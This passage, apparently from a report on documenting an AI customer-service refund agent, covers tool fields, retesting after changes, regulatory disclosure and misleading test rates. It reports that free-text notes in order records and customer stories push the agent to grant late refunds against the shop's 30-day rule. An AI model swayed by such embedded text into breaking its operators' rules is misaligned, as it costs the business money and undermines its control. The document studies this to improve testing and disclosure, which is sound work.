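For the refund agent, the diagram would show a line between the harness and the order database. The line would look the same whether the database returned only a price and a delivery date, or also a note to the agent to keep a customer happy. Yet in the replays, the note made a late refund far more likely. The developers should list every field each tool returns, and mark the ones where people can write free text.

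Rausch and Wittek describe their own experience and did not measure whether their diagrams help other developers make changes safely. Their more detailed diagrams also show the order of tasks, which suits a test generator that follows a fixed loop. The refund agent chooses its steps at run time, so the shop should label any such diagram of it as a typical run.

### When statements lapse

Ge and colleagues warn that changes to a prompt, model or interface can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted. After such a change, a statement about measured behaviour that gives its date and configuration remains true of the agent that was tested, but nobody can safely use it to predict what the current agent will do.

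| What changes | What lapses | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | All measured rates and patterns seen in use | Repeating both sets of test runs, and looking for the old patterns in new traces |
| The system prompt | The quoted instructions, measured rates and patterns seen in use | Copying the new text, repeating both tests and adding requests that the new wording concerns |
| A tool or its description | Measured rates and patterns seen in use, and the overpayment guarantee if the tool can move money | Reading the tool's code, checking simultaneous payments and repeating both tests |
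| The harness | Measured rates, patterns seen in use and any limits that the harness enforces | Checking those limits in the code and repeating both tests, with some long conversations |
| The runtime data | Measured rates for requests that contain the new kind of data | Testing a new random sample that includes such requests |

Both enforced statements still hold when the model changes, because the refund function runs the same checks whatever the model outputs. Putting important rules in code therefore reduces retesting as well as giving protection. While the 30-day rule exists only in the prompt, the shop has to test it again after each update. If the function checked the date, the shop would have to recheck the rule only when someone changed that code, the date field or the ways to pay out money.

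Even small changes to the prompt can change an agent's behaviour. In the earlier two-by-two experiment, adding one friendly sentence had little effect without the credit tool and a large effect with it. Developers can't reliably tell in advance which edits are harmless, so they should treat the old rates as out of date until they have rerun the tests.

To retest the agent, the shop can reuse the same 300 late requests and compare the old and new versions case by case. But if developers adjust the prompt until the agent handles all 300 correctly, the result will overstate how well it handles other requests. The shop should therefore draw a fresh sample to measure the rate it publishes.

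Changes in the data are the easiest to miss because no version number changes. If employees start writing notes in order records in November, the configuration is still number 14, but it was tested on records without notes. The shop could measure the share of orders with notes each week and retest when it rises. It could also give every measured statement an expiry date, say three months after the test, to limit the damage from changes that nobody thought to track.

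Annex IV lets providers describe "pre-determined changes" to a system and its performance in advance, so a company that replaces its model every quarter could document the retest along with the replacement. A regulator may have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change of design for a system that was in service before the AI Act's duties applied. The experiments with different models suggest that it often should, even if the surrounding code is unchanged.

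### Staleness, length, secrecy and false comfort

Such a page can go out of date quickly, because developers may edit instructions every few days. Each retest of the refund agent takes 600 runs, so a shop that edited its prompt weekly would need 31,200 runs a year. Releasing its edits together once a month would reduce that to 7,200. The shop could also have a program mark rates as lapsed whenever a version number changes, and publish the page even when most of them have lapsed. That page would be less useful but still truthful. An ordinary description goes out of date just as quickly without showing it, whereas the marks might prompt someone to ask why nobody has tested the current version.

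Length is a more difficult problem. Every new test adds a row, and few people will read a page that has grown into forty. The Court of Justice rejected the description of every step for much the same reason. The shop could keep the full test reports separately and limit the page to statements that would change what somebody does. An employee needs to know that a note can lead to a late refund, so that she can write notes more carefully, but not whether the agent looks up an order before or after asking what went wrong. A regulator might need both, so the shop will probably also have to keep a longer version.

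Companies also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise such a secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case. Much of the refund agent's page would reveal little to a competitor, since the shop can publish the agent's failure rate without its whole prompt.

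The risk of misuse is a better reason for caution. If the shop announced that late customers who mention a child's birthday often get store credit, more customers would probably claim a birthday to get the credit. The shop could reasonably keep that row out of the public version until it had fixed the problem, as long as it noted the omission and published nothing that implied the opposite. The risk of misuse would not justify refusing an explanation to a customer who had a legal right to one.

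The most serious objection is that a neat page may make people trust the agent more than the evidence justifies. A reader may take "no refunds in 300 runs" to mean "never", although the test shows only that the rate is probably below about 1%. Higher-stakes industries need much stronger evidence. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same calculation that gives the 1% limit, supporting that claim by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such an error.

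Even the rows marked "Enforced by code" can mislead. They depend on assumptions, such as the refund function being the only way to return money, and a reader may take "enforced" to mean that nothing can go wrong. In the Austrian case, too, the woman had received information about her credit assessment that she would have been wrong to rely on.

The shop can reduce this risk by putting the worst known failure at the top of the page and having someone other than the author check a few statements at random each month. To find out what readers conclude, it could also ask ten employees to read the page and predict what the agent would do in ten cases, including a late order with a note and two $120 returns from one order. If most of them confidently predicted that the agent would refuse the late order, the page would have misled them, even though every statement on it was true.
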